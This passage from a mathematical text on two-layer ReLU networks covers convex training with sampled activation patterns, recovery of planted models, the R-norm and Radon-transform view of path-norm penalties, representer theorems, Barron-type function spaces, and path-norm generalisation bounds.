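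If η_g is the probability that a random Gaussian gate produces pattern g, the resulting kernel on the training data is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of the gated network. The NTK describes training in the limit of infinite width, where each neuron's weights barely change from their starting values. For two inputs x and x′ at an angle θ, it equals (π₀ − θ)(x·x′)/(2π₀), with π₀ = 3.14… . It depends on the inputs but not on the targets, so it cannot adapt to which patterns are useful for predicting them.

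To adapt the kernel, Dwaraknath and colleagues set each η_g to the length of its block, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and solve again. Short blocks then get a heavier penalty and shrink further. Repeating this leads to the group-lasso solution, because ½(‖u‖²/η + η) has its minimum value, ‖u‖, at η = ‖u‖.

The earlier example with inputs 1 and −1, targets 2 and 1, and λ = 0.5 shows the effect. Each pattern has probability ½, so the fixed kernel predicts 1 and 0.5, half of each target. With repeated reweighting, the first prediction rises to 1.33, then 1.45, and approaches its group-lasso value of 1.5. The second prediction stays at 0.5 because it already equals its group-lasso value.

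The reweighted solution can never have a higher group-lasso objective than the NTK solution, but it isn't guaranteed to predict better on new data. Reweighting had higher test accuracy than the NTK on 19 of 33 UCI datasets with at most 1,000 examples, the same on seven and lower on seven. With reweighting, accuracy rose from 41.7 to 62.5 percent on one breast-cancer dataset but fell from 100 to 74 percent on Australian credit data.

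### How many patterns are enough

In one experiment with 300 random examples and ten inputs, about 30 sampled patterns were enough to bring the objective close to its lowest value, although the counting formula allows almost 10¹⁷ patterns. Kim and Pilanci (2024) report this result in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* and prove a guarantee for the sampled program. They call it a relaxation, but it keeps the cone constraints, so its minimum T̃ is an upper bound on the optimum T.

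The theorem assumes that every entry of X is an independent standard Gaussian, that n/d equals a constant c ≥ 1, and that d is large enough. The width must be at least the critical width and at least 320(√c + 1)² log(n/δ), where δ controls the chance of failure, and the number of sampled patterns is half the width. Then, with high probability,

T ≤ T̃ ≤ C √(log 2n) T

for some constant C. Unlike the full program, the sampled one takes only polynomial time in n and d to solve.

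The proof first shows that, without the cone constraints, sampling raises the minimum by at most a constant factor. Restoring the constraints requires a cone decomposition, which for Gaussian data adds a factor of at most 2 + 200c√(c log 2n) because the sampled cones are wide enough. With n = d = 1,000, this factor is about 550, and the required width is about 15,000 for δ = 0.01. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error grows with n than for choosing the number of patterns in practice.

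Kim and Pilanci extend the result to gradient descent. Each stationary point of the weight decay objective corresponds to a global optimum of a convex program that contains only the network's patterns. If fewer than half of the initial patterns change during training, and those that change are random, the network's patterns are close to a random sample and the same √(log n) guarantee applies. Kim and Pilanci counted the patterns that changed on random data and MNIST, and the counts were consistent with this assumption. This may help explain why gradient descent often works well on wide networks.

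Sampled convex programs may be less reliable on real data. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, warn that these programs are sensitive to the choice of patterns and can do much worse than SGD. They suggest training a network with SGD first, then solving the convex program with the pattern and output sign of each of its neurons. The original network is a feasible solution of this program, so the new one cannot have a higher objective. Earlier methods gave each pattern both a positive and a negative block, which doubled the number of neurons and made it unclear whether convex training or the extra width caused any improvement.

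### Recovering a planted model

Training can reach a low objective without finding the rule that generated the data. In *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) study whether it finds the rule when the targets come from a simple planted model. In their clearest result, the targets are exactly linear, y = Xw*, and the network has a linear term alongside its ReLU neurons. Among all networks that fit the data exactly, they choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

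If X has independent Gaussian entries and n > 2d, then with high probability the optimal network is the planted linear model and all the ReLU neurons are zero, however many there are. If n is between d and 2d, ordinary linear regression still recovers w*, but the network fails to recover it with high probability for any w* whose outputs on the training examples are all nonnegative.

Their proof relies on a *neural isometry condition*, which requires that for every activation pattern

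‖XᵀD_gX(XᵀX)⁻¹w*‖ < ‖w*‖.

The condition requires that the examples on one side of any plane not account for too much of the data. If a pattern switches every example on, D_g is the identity and the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the condition fails. A ReLU neuron with weights in that pattern's cone is linear on all the training data, so it can match the linear term at the same penalty. For Gaussian data, the chance that this pattern exists is the number of possible patterns divided by 2ⁿ, which is ½ when n = 2d. The chance quickly approaches 1 as n falls below 2d and 0 as n rises above it.

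The guarantees are weaker for other models. With noisy linear targets, Wang and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of d log n examples. For a single planted ReLU neuron, it again requires n > 2d if the network has a normalisation layer. Without that layer, they prove recovery only as n goes to infinity. All these results describe the optimal network, which gradient descent may not reach.

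*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025) considers planted networks in which most of the individual input weights are zero. With fixed gates, the squared loss is convex in the products of the input and output weights, but the limit on the number of nonzero weights is not. The paper's method, iterative hard thresholding, takes a gradient step and then sets all but the largest weights to zero.

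They prove that the method recovers the planted weights when the data are Gaussian, the gates include every pattern that sparse neurons can produce, each pattern is active on a fixed share of the examples, and any two patterns differ on a fixed share. Their theorem also requires the method to keep at least 32 times as many nonzero weights as the planted network has.

The experiments used random gates and updated them during training, which goes beyond the convex setting. On MNIST images of zeros and ones, a network with ten neurons and 100 nonzero weights reached 99.2 percent accuracy in 1.7 seconds. Iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a dense network and gradually removes small weights, reached 50.2 percent in 20.6 seconds. This task is easy, since a single neuron with one pixel as input reached 98.9 percent. With all ten digits and 1,000 nonzero weights, accuracy was 88.7 percent,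 compared with 77.7 percent for pruning, but training took three times as long.

### Robust regression and preference learning

Yin and Lesage-Landry use convex training to make networks less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. They penalise an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit change in the input. The problem becomes convex once they fix the activation patterns, the output weights and some auxiliary variables in the bound. They alternate between updating the auxiliary variables and solving for the input weights. The objective never increases, but the method may not reach the global minimum.

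The experiments used networks of 100 neurons on several UCI regression tasks, with attacks that altered the inputs to increase the error. On four datasets (solar, machine, servo and wine), with at least one starting method, only the convex step gave the lowest median error at every attack strength tested, including no attack.

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, apply convex training to language models, though only to a small part of them. Their method, COALA, trains on pairs of responses in which one is preferred. It freezes the language model's weights and uses the model's internal features as inputs to a small two-layer ReLU network. It trains this network with a sampled convex program, then freezes the hidden layer and refits the output weights by logistic regression, which is also convex.

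The experiments compared COALA with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that updates the language model itself. For Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset of tutoring conversations, COALA used 17.6 percent as much computation as DPO. Its length-adjusted win rate against a reference model on the AlpacaEval2 benchmark was 40.9 percent, almost the same as DPO's 40.7 percent. On film reviews, COALA's win rate was 27.6 percent and DPO's was 21.8 percent. In a survey of 107 people, COALA's responses won 39.1 percent of the time on the tutoring data, compared with 28.8 percent for DPO.

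Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that the method cannot learn a preference if the frozen features lack the information that preference depends on. They also cite Kim and Pilanci's theorem as evidence that sampling patterns does almost no harm. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and allows a logarithmic factor, so it does not establish this for a language model's features.

### Checking a solution

A solver's duality gap, the difference between its objective and its best lower bound, applies only to the program it was given. In the example where we sampled only one pattern, the gap can be zero at an objective of 8, although the true optimum is 6. To check the full problem, we need the earlier dual test, which covers every possible neuron, not just those with sampled patterns.

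The network from the cone decomposition has an objective of 6.1 and residuals (0.6, −0.8). The maximum of |Σ_i r_i (u·x_i)₊| over all unit directions u is 0.8, below the limit λ = 1, so we can multiply the residuals by 1.25 and still satisfy every constraint. The dual objective is then about 5.5, so the network's objective is at most 0.6 above the optimum. When finding the exact maximum is too slow, we can scale the residuals using a simple upper bound on it, such as Σ_i |r_i|‖x_i‖. This still gives a valid lower bound on the optimum, though often a weak one.

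We should also repeat the sampling and increase the number of patterns until the objective and test accuracy settle. Mishkin and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000 patterns on a UCI dataset of primary tumours, with ten random samples each. The spread of test accuracies was stable across penalty strengths even with few patterns. If results vary more than this, a sensible next step is to add the patterns of a network trained by gradient descent.

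If a network of fixed size is narrower than the critical width, a gap between it and the convex solution does not necessarily mean that gradient descent has failed. For one-dimensional inputs, the critical width is easy to find. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ₂-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) gives a convex program with a single solution of four blocks, and the critical width is the number of nonzero blocks. In higher dimensions, Yin and Lesage-Landry's method allows a fair comparison because it keeps the original width.

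A fair comparison with gradient descent should use the same penalty, cover several step sizes and random seeds, and include tuning time. It should also report test accuracy separately from the training objective, because solving the convex program more reliably did not always give better predictions on the UCI datasets.

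## Reading what kind of function the penalty prefers

The path norm is a sum over weights, but predictions depend only on the function that the weights produce. With one input, penalising the path norm is the same as penalising the total change in the function's slope. With several inputs, it penalises bending across hyperplanes (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts). The penalty is therefore lower for functions that vary in only a few directions than for isolated bumps. Many functions can tie for the lowest penalty, and which of them training selects depends partly on whether the penalty includes the biases.

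Unless the text says otherwise, the biases in this section are free, and so is a constant added to the network's output.

### One input: the total change in slope

The cost of a function is the smallest path norm of any network that represents it. No finite network represents a smooth curve exactly, so the cost of a curve is the limit for networks that approximate it more and more closely. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove that for one input this cost is

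max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

The first term adds up the size of every change in slope, whether upward or downward. Each kink contributes the size of its jump in slope to the integral. The second term is the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the two far ends.

The function 1 − |x − 1| fits the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Its slope changes from 1 to −1, so the first term is 2. Its end slopes sum to 0, so the second term is 0 and the penalty is 2. The network 1 − (x − 1)₊ − (1 − x)₊ achieves this penalty with two neurons and an output constant of 1. No other fit has a lower penalty, because every fit has an average slope of 1 between the first two points and −1 between the last two, so its slope must change by at least 2.

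The formula follows from grouping neurons by the side on which they are active. After rescaling, a neuron with one input is either (x − k)₊, which is active to the right of k, or (k − x)₊, which is active to the left. Both have a kink of size 1 at k, and they differ only by the linear function x − k. The absolute weights of the neurons with a kink at k must add up to at least the size of the change in slope there, so the path norm is at least ∫ |f″|.

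Far to the right, only the right-facing neurons are on, so f′(∞) is the sum of their magnitudes. Likewise, f′(−∞) is minus the sum of the magnitudes of the left-facing neurons. The end slopes therefore add up to the difference between the two sums, which cannot exceed the path norm either.

Savarese and colleagues show that the larger of these two lower bounds is always achievable. If the first is larger, we can divide each kink between the two kinds of neuron to get the right overall slope without increasing the penalty. Otherwise, the network needs additional neurons whose kinks cancel. For example, f(x) = x has no curvature, but its minimum penalty is 2 because the network has to represent it as (x)₊ − (−x)₊. Many authors avoid this complication by adding an unpenalised linear term (a skip connection) to the network. The minimum penalty is then ∫ |f″|.

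### Many functions tie

Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighbouring data points with straight lines gives an exact fit with the smallest possible penalty, if we choose the slopes beyond the first and last points correctly. They also show that for any λ and essentially any loss, some optimal function has all its kinks at the training inputs.

Joining the points with straight lines is usually not the only optimal fit. Consider the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0). The slope has to fall from 1 to −1 between x = 1 and x = 2, and the penalty is 2 however it falls. The function can turn flat at x = 1 and start falling at x = 2, keep rising to a peak at x = 1.5, or follow a parabola. These fits predict 1, 1.5 and 1.25 at x = 1.5, and the path norm doesn't favour any of them.

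Different functions can also tie for the minimum cost in training. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 neurons, using λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed visibly different functions. Training networks with two, three and four hidden layers also produced functions that minimised this cost, though this was a single example.

### How penalising the biases breaks ties

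When weight decay includes the biases, a neuron of magnitude a and offset t costs |a|√(1 + t²), as we saw earlier. With one input, |t| is the distance from zero to the neuron's kink. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, show that with a free linear term the cost of a function becomes

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx.

For the four points above, this gives different costs to the three fits:

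| Shape between x = 1 and x = 2 | Prediction at x = 1.5 | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalised biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, with two kinks | 1 | 2 | 3.650 |
| Parabola | 1.25 | 2 | 3.620 |
| Peak, with one kink | 1.5 | 2 | 3.606 |

The single peak has the smallest penalty of all exact fits. Merging two such kinks into one at their average position lowers the penalty only when the biases are penalised. The penalty then falls because √(1 + x²) curves upward, so its value at an average is below the average of its values.

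Boursier and Flammarion prove that the exact fit with the smallest penalty is unique when the penalty includes the biases. This fit also has the fewest possible kinks, provided the data contain no long convex or concave stretch. Fewer kinks need not mean better predictions. In the example, the one-kink solution makes the most extreme prediction of the three.

Penalising the biases also makes the result depend on where we place zero. If we add 100 to every input in the example, the penalty on the peak rises from 3.6 to about 203, although the function has the same shape. The advantage of one kink over two shrinks from 0.04 to less than a millionth, because √(1 + x²) is almost a straight line that far from zero. Centring the inputs before training avoids this.

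Other weightings by position can have the opposite effect. *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (DeVore, Nowak and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller weight to neurons that bend the function near the edge of the input region, since these affect only a small part of that region. The paper uses this weighting to describe which functions small networks approximate well and does not propose it as a way to break ties. The merging argument above needs a weight that curves upward. If the weight curves downward, splitting a kink in two lowers the penalty.

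### Several inputs and the Radon transform

With d inputs, the neuron a(u·x + t)₊ bends the function along the hyperplane u·x = −t, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. A natural guess is that the penalty on a function is its total curvature over a large ball of radius r, divided by r^(d−1) because the area of each hyperplane inside the ball grows at that rate.

Savarese and colleagues show that this guess fails by building a bump from neurons facing in every direction, arranged so that their bends almost cancel far from the centre. The averaged curvature of the bump goes to zero as the ball grows, so the guess would give the bump a penalty of zero. Since such bumps can fit any finite data set, we could then fit any finite data set with zero penalty.

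Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found the correct penalty using the Radon transform, the mathematics behind medical CT scans. A scanner measures the total density of the body along many lines, and a computer reconstructs the density at each point. In general, the Radon transform Rf(u, s) is the total of f over the hyperplane u·x = s, where u is a unit direction and s is a position.

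In a network the problem runs the other way. Suppose the neurons have a smooth density α(u, s) over hyperplanes. The sum of the second derivatives of f along the d coordinate axes, known as the Laplacian, is then

Δf(x) = ∫ α(u, u·x) du.

The curvature at x is therefore the total weight of all the neurons whose hyperplanes pass through x. We know this total at every point and want the weight on each hyperplane. The reconstruction formula for CT scans has a counterpart that solves this problem. It takes d − 1 more derivatives, in addition to the two in the Laplacian. For an odd number of inputs and a function that is smooth and fades fast enough, the cost is

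‖f‖_R = 1/(2(2π₀)^(d−1)) ∫∫ |∂^(d+1) Rf(u, s)/∂s^(d+1)| ds du,

where π₀ = 3.14… . In words, we add up f over each hyperplane, measure how unevenly this total changes as the hyperplane slides along its direction, and combine the results over all directions. Ongie and colleagues call this cost the R-norm. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point, so the Radon transform is f itself and the formula reduces to ∫ |f″|. With three inputs it contains a fourth derivative.

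For an even number of inputs, a filter that depends on all values of s replaces the derivative. ReLU networks have kinks and do not decay at infinity, so Ongie and colleagues extend the definition to cover them. Under the extended definition, if no two neurons in a finite network share a hyperplane, the network's R-norm is Σ_j |a_j|, which is its path norm.

The R-norm is zero for linear functions, so it matches the path norm of networks with a free linear term. Without that term, the smallest path norm that represents f is at least the larger of ‖f‖_R and 2‖g‖ and at most their sum, where g is the average gradient of f far from the origin. With one input, it always equals the larger. For example, |x| + x has path norm 2 because it is the single neuron 2(x)₊. With two inputs, it can equal the sum. The function |x_1| + x_2 has path norm 4 because neurons that bend the function along x_1 add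 no slope along x_2.

### The representer theorem

We can now search over functions instead of weights. The problem is to minimise the training loss plus λ‖f‖_R over all functions that have a finite R-norm and grow no faster than linearly. Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, prove that some solution is an ordinary ReLU network plus a linear function,

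f(x) = Σ_j v_j (w_j·x + b_j)₊ + c·x + c_0,

with at most n − (d + 1) neurons. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representer theorem, because it reduces a problem over infinitely many functions to one with a finite formula. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The loss is strictly convex in the predictions, does not jump upward in a limit, and grows without bound as the predictions grow. Squared loss qualifies. The logistic loss does not, because it approaches zero for large correct predictions.
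- The predictions depend linearly and continuously on f, and some function in the space produces any given list of n predictions. This holds if the training inputs are all different.
- Two linear functions that agree at every training input are the same function. This means that the inputs do not all lie in one hyperplane, so there must be at least d + 1 of them.

The last assumption excludes small image data sets. For example, 50 images of 100 pixels each always lie in a common hyperplane.

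The network needs at most n − (d + 1) neurons, because the linear part's d + 1 unpenalised coefficients account for d + 1 of the n dimensions in which the predictions can vary. The three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) therefore need at most 3 − 2 = 1 neuron, and x − 2(x − 1)₊, which equals 1 − |x − 1|, fits them with one. With 100 examples and ten inputs, 89 neurons are enough.

The earlier result for measures, with its limit of n + 1 neurons, relies on similar geometry but applies to a simpler setting. There the biases were penalised or absent, so the neurons corresponded to points on a sphere, a closed and bounded set. With unpenalised biases, the hyperplanes can move off to infinity, and a sequence of improving networks might have no limit. Parhi and Nowak therefore had to prove that a solution exists. Their theorem also compares the network with every function in the space, whereas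 the earlier one compared it with other ways of distributing weight over neurons.

Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, prove a version with a limit of n neurons that does not require the loss to be convex. They also prove a converse, that any global minimum of training with weight decay solves the problem over functions if the network has at least n neurons and a free linear term.

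Kernel methods also have a representer theorem, but the R-norm is not the norm of any kernel space. In a kernel space, any two functions satisfy ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖². Ongie and colleagues point out that the R-norm violates this identity. Two neurons of magnitude 1 with different directions each have an R-norm of 1, while their sum and difference both have an R-norm of 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

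### Cheap functions

A ridge function has the form g(u·x), so it varies in only one direction. Its R-norm is ∫ |g″|, however many inputs there are. For example, the ridge (1 − |u·x|)₊ has slope changes of 1, −2 and 1, so its R-norm is 4. The R-norm of a sum of ridge functions is at most the sum of their R-norms.

A ridge function can also be rough. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, note that its profile g needs only two square-integrable derivatives to have a finite norm on a bounded region. Functions that vary in every direction may need many more. Ongie and colleagues prove that, when the number of inputs d is odd, a function has a finite R-norm if all its derivatives up to order d + 1 are integrable. This means four derivatives with three inputs and 102 with 101 inputs. The condition is not necessary, since ridge functions can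 have a finite norm without meeting it.

The penalty therefore suits targets that depend on a few combinations of the inputs, even if they change sharply along those combinations. These directions do not have to be specified in advance, because the network learns them during training. For the same reason, networks can have better estimation rates than kernel methods in this space.

### Costly functions

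A neuron bends the function along an entire hyperplane, so to make an isolated bump, a network needs neurons in many directions whose effects cancel outside the bump. With three inputs, the bump that equals (1 − ‖x‖²)² inside the unit ball and zero outside has height 1 and, by the formula of Ongie and colleagues, a penalty of about 46.3, compared with 4 for the ridge of the same height and half-width.

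The penalty is larger for narrow features. Making a function ten times narrower while keeping its height multiplies its R-norm by ten, so the narrowed bump has an R-norm of 463. Ongie and colleagues regard this as desirable. If narrow spikes had a small R-norm, the function that fits the data with the smallest R-norm could be one with a spike at every training example, and the network would learn nothing about the points in between.

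The penalty on a bump function grows with the number of inputs, d, at a rate that depends on the bump's shape. Ongie and colleagues gave a family of bumps whose penalty is at most 2d(d + 5). They also claimed a lower bound that grows like d², but Wojtowytsch (2022), in *Optimal Bump Functions for Shallow ReLU Networks*, found an error in the proof. For odd d, Wojtowytsch looked for the function with the smallest penalty among those that equal 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ball. Exactly one solution is radially symmetric, and its penalty grows in proportion to d. It is not known whether there are also solutions without this symmetry.

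This solution also shows that weight decay is an imperfect way to keep a function from changing quickly. The solution's steepest slope grows like √d. The cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖) meets the same requirements with a slope of 1, but its weight-decay penalty is infinite for a two-layer network.

A flat top makes the bump much more expensive. If the function has to equal 1 on a whole ball of radius ε, Wojtowytsch proves that the cost grows at least as fast as

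ε² √d (1 − ε²)^(−(d+1)/2).

For ε = ½, the last factor is about 1.8 with three inputs and 1.8 million with 99. In a network with two hidden layers, the weight decay penalty grows only like d^(1/3)/(1 − ε) instead of exponentially. The two-layer network's penalty is therefore poorly suited to data in which one class forms a compact region surrounded by another.

Some simple piecewise-linear functions have an infinite penalty. With two inputs, the pyramid (1 − |x_1| − |x_2|)₊ has creases along both axes that stop at the edge of its base. A neuron's crease extends along an entire line, and no finite total weight can cancel the unwanted parts. A network with two hidden layers can represent the pyramid with five neurons. Four compute |x_1| and |x_2|, and the fifth applies the ReLU to 1 − |x_1| − |x_2|.

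Ongie and colleagues proved that almost all piecewise-linear functions that vanish outside a bounded region have infinite R-norm when there are two or more inputs. They conjectured that a continuous piecewise-linear function has finite R-norm only if a finite two-layer network represents it exactly, and McCarty later proved this. Infinite width therefore lets a network represent smooth functions with finite R-norm, but no new piecewise-linear ones.

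A two-layer network can fit any finite set of examples with distinct inputs using a finite path norm, including samples of the pyramid, whose own norm is infinite. But the path norm grows without limit as the network approximates the pyramid more closely over the whole plane.

### Barron, variation and Radon spaces

Researchers have studied these costs under several names. Most of the definitions differ in how they treat biases and linear functions.

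| Name | Cost of the neuron v(w·x + b)₊ | Cost of the linear function c·x |
|---|---|---|
| Bach's variation norm (F₁) | \|v\|√(‖w‖² + b²) | More than zero |
| Barron norm | \|v\|(‖w‖ + \|b\|) | More than zero |
| Barron semi-norm | \|v\|‖w‖ | 2‖c‖ |
| R-norm, or Radon total variation | \|v\|‖w‖ | 0 |

The first two never differ by more than a factor of √2. Both penalise biases, so they change when we shift the inputs, unlike the last two. The last two are semi-norms, because both are zero for nonzero constants, and the R-norm is also zero for linear functions. The Radon-BV space of Parhi and Nowak contains the functions with finite R-norm. To obtain a true norm, they add terms for the values of f at the origin and at the point one unit along each of the d axes.

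Most of these differences disappear on a bounded region. A neuron whose hyperplane misses the unit ball is either zero or linear on the whole ball, so only neurons with offsets between −1 and 1 matter. This limits their biases even when the penalty doesn't include them. Parhi and Nowak (2021) use this to prove that the Radon-BV space on the unit ball contains the same functions as the variation space of ReLU neurons. The two norms differ by at most a factor that depends on d.

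The norm also depends on the region. Over the whole line, x² has infinite norm because its slope never stops changing. On the interval from −1 to 1, its norm is 4, because we can extend it outside the interval with straight lines. Parhi and Nowak define the norm on a region this way, as the smallest norm of any extension. The Radon formula for the R-norm, by contrast, uses the function's values everywhere, so *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) needs additional tools to study bounded open regions.

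DeVore and colleagues argue that even this definition takes too little account of the region. Their weighting by distance from the edge makes the space strictly larger, yet small networks still approximate its functions at the same rate. The appropriate weights depend on the region's shape and differ between a ball and a cube.

The name "Barron space" causes particular confusion. Barron's original work in the 1990s measured functions by their Fourier transform, which describes a function as a sum of waves. The spectral Barron norm of order s is

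∫ (1 + ‖ω‖)^s |f̂(ω)| dω,

where f̂(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. A finite norm of order 2 implies a finite variation norm on a bounded region, but the converse is false. A single ReLU neuron with a kink inside the region has infinite spectral norm of order 2, because sharp kinks contain too many high frequencies. Results for one kind of Barron space therefore do not automatically apply to the other.

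Ongie and Parhi give a common construction for these spaces that starts with any model and any penalty on its parameters. It assigns each function the smallest penalty among all the parameters that produce it, and extends this value to functions that the model can only approximate. For kernel methods, this gives the usual kernel norm. For two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay, free biases and a free linear term, it gives exactly the R-norm. The spectral Barron spaces also fit the framework, with waves instead of neurons as the building blocks.

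The same construction gives a different kind of space for networks with more than two layers. Ongie and Parhi prove that, with at least two inputs and two outputs, the set of functions with cost at most 1 is not convex, which agrees with the earlier calculation for three-layer branches.

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, keep the set convex at every depth by using a path norm instead of weight decay. Their norm extends the neural gauge from training outputs to whole functions and deeper networks. For ReLU networks with one input variable, they prove that extra layers enlarge the set of functions with norm at most 1 by no more than a constant factor. Rapidly oscillating functions therefore still have a large norm at any depth, even though deep networks can represent them with few neurons.

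## Turning a measured path norm into a bound on test error

Limiting the path norm also limits how well a network can fit random labels, which gives a bound on the generalisation gap that doesn't depend on width. We can compute this bound for any trained network, but it is often too large to be useful. Theory also predicts how fast test error falls as we add examples, if the function we want to learn has a small norm and training reaches a global minimum.

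Until we reach those predictions, we assume that the networks have no biases, or that their biases are penalised and treated as weights on a constant input of 1. In the second case, the constant counts towards the length of each input. The bound fails with unpenalised biases, because the neuron (u·x + t)₊ has path norm 1 however large t is, so its outputs can be arbitrarily large.

### Rademacher complexity

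Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Give each training example a sign σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each set of signs, find the function in the class F whose outputs agree with them best, and then average over all the signs:

R(F) = (1/n) E max_{f in F} Σ_i σ_i f(x_i).

A class with high complexity can fit labels unrelated to the inputs, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence of a good fit to new data.

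Suppose the inputs are x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0, 1), and consider all networks with path norm at most 1. If the two random signs agree, the largest signed sum of outputs is √2 ≈ 1.41, which a single neuron with direction (0.71, 0.71) achieves. If the signs differ, the largest sum is 1. The average is about 1.21, and dividing by n = 2 gives a complexity of 0.60.

The connection with the generalisation gap comes from comparing the training set with a second set of n new examples. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other set changes the sign of their difference in loss, and it doesn't change the probabilities because both sets come from the same source. The difference between the two average losses is therefore a sum with random signs. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than the network's output. The standard theorem then says that, with probability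 at least 1 − δ, every function in F has a generalisation gap of at most

2R(F) + 3√[ln(2/δ)/(2n)].

This holds for all functions in the class at once, so it also holds for the one that training selects.

### From the path norm to a linear class

Let F contain all networks with path norm at most B, whatever their width. Four steps bound its complexity.

1. **Pull out the path norm.** Write the network as Σ_j a_j (u_j·x)₊ with unit directions u_j. Its sum with the random signs is Σ_j a_j [Σ_i σ_i (u_j·x_i)₊]. Since Σ_j |a_j| ≤ B, this is at most B times the largest value of |Σ_i σ_i (u·x_i)₊| over all unit directions u.

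2. **Reduce to one neuron.** Only one direction is left, so the number of neurons no longer matters. A combination of neurons can't match the signs better than the best single neuron with the same total magnitude. The maximisation is the same one as in the dual problem, with random signs in place of the residuals. Removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2, because the neuron may have to match either the signs or their opposites.

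3. **Remove the ReLU.** Fix every sign except σ_i. Averaging over its two values gives half the largest value, over pairs of directions u and u′, of A(u) + A(u′) + (u·x_i)₊ − (u′·x_i)₊, where A collects the other terms. The difference between the two ReLU outputs is at most |u·x_i − u′·x_i|. We can drop this absolute value, because exchanging u and u′ leaves A(u) + A(u′) unchanged. Replacing (u·x_i)₊ with u·x_i therefore never lowers the average, and we can repeat this for each example. This step is known as contraction.

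4. **Bound the linear class.** The largest value of Σ_i σ_i u·x_i over unit directions is the length of the vector Σ_i σ_i x_i. In its average squared length, the products of different examples cancel, which leaves Σ_i ‖x_i‖². The average length is at most the square root of this.

Together the steps give

R(F) ≤ (2B/n) √(Σ_i ‖x_i‖²),

which is 2B/√n when every input has length 1. In the example with two inputs, the bound is 1.41, compared with the true value of 0.60. Neither the width nor the number of inputs appears in it.

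The ℓ1 path norm gives a similar result that depends only weakly on the input dimension d. *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (Liu, Dadi and Cevher, 2024) uses Gaussian complexity, which replaces the random signs with normally distributed numbers. If every input coordinate is at most 1 in absolute value, 8B² ln d/ε² examples are enough to bring the complexity down to ε. For B = 10, ε = 0.1 and d = 784, this is about 530,000 examples. Doubling d would add only about 55,000.

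### When a norm makes width irrelevant

Not every limit on the weights has this property. Neyshabur and colleagues worked out which of their group norms do. Recall that γ_{p,q} takes the p-norm of the weights entering each unit, combines the units in a layer with a q-norm and multiplies the layers together. For two layers, their bound on the complexity of networks with γ_{p,q} ≤ γ is 2γ times the complexity of linear functions with ‖w‖_p ≤ 1, times

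m^max(0, 1 − 1/p − 1/q).

The width m therefore drops out exactly when 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1.

| What we limit | p | q | Growth with width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 2 | None |
| ℓ1 norm of the weights entering each unit | 1 | ∞ | None |
| Euclidean length of the weights entering each unit | 2 | ∞ | √m |
| Sum of cubed absolute weights | 3 | 3 | m^(1/3) |

Weight decay only just meets the condition, since ½ + ½ = 1.

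Splitting neurons shows why the condition matters. Suppose we replace every neuron with k copies, each with the same input weights and 1/k of the output weight. The function stays the same, but the first layer's norm grows by a factor of k^(1/q) and the output weights' norm shrinks by a factor of k^(1−1/p). If 1/p + 1/q is less than 1, γ_{p,q} therefore falls towards zero as k grows. A limit on γ_{p,q} then doesn't restrict which functions two-layer networks can represent, because a wide enough network can represent any of them within the limit. With p = 2, q = ∞ and 100 copies, γ_{p,q} falls by a factor of 10, as φ_2 did when we split a neuron earlier.

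If the condition holds, splitting doesn't help, and the best way to match random signs is to put all the weight on one neuron. For networks with three or more layers, Neyshabur and colleagues prove that the dependence on width is unavoidable when the condition fails, since such networks can then produce every possible labelling of any number of points with an arbitrarily small γ. Even when the condition holds, their upper bound doubles with each extra layer.

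### Putting numbers into the bound

The theorem requires us to fix the limit B before seeing the data, but we only know a network's path norm after training. We therefore apply the theorem to every limit B = 1, 2, 3, … at once, allowing each a failure probability of δ/(B(B + 1)), so that these probabilities add up to δ. We then measure the path norm κ of the trained network and take B to be the next whole number above it, which loosens the bound only slightly. This is an a posteriori bound, because it uses a quantity measured after training.

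Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, write out the result with all its constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(4/n)(κ + 1)√(Σ_i ‖x_i‖²) + 3√[ln(2(κ + 1)(κ + 2)/δ)/(2n)].

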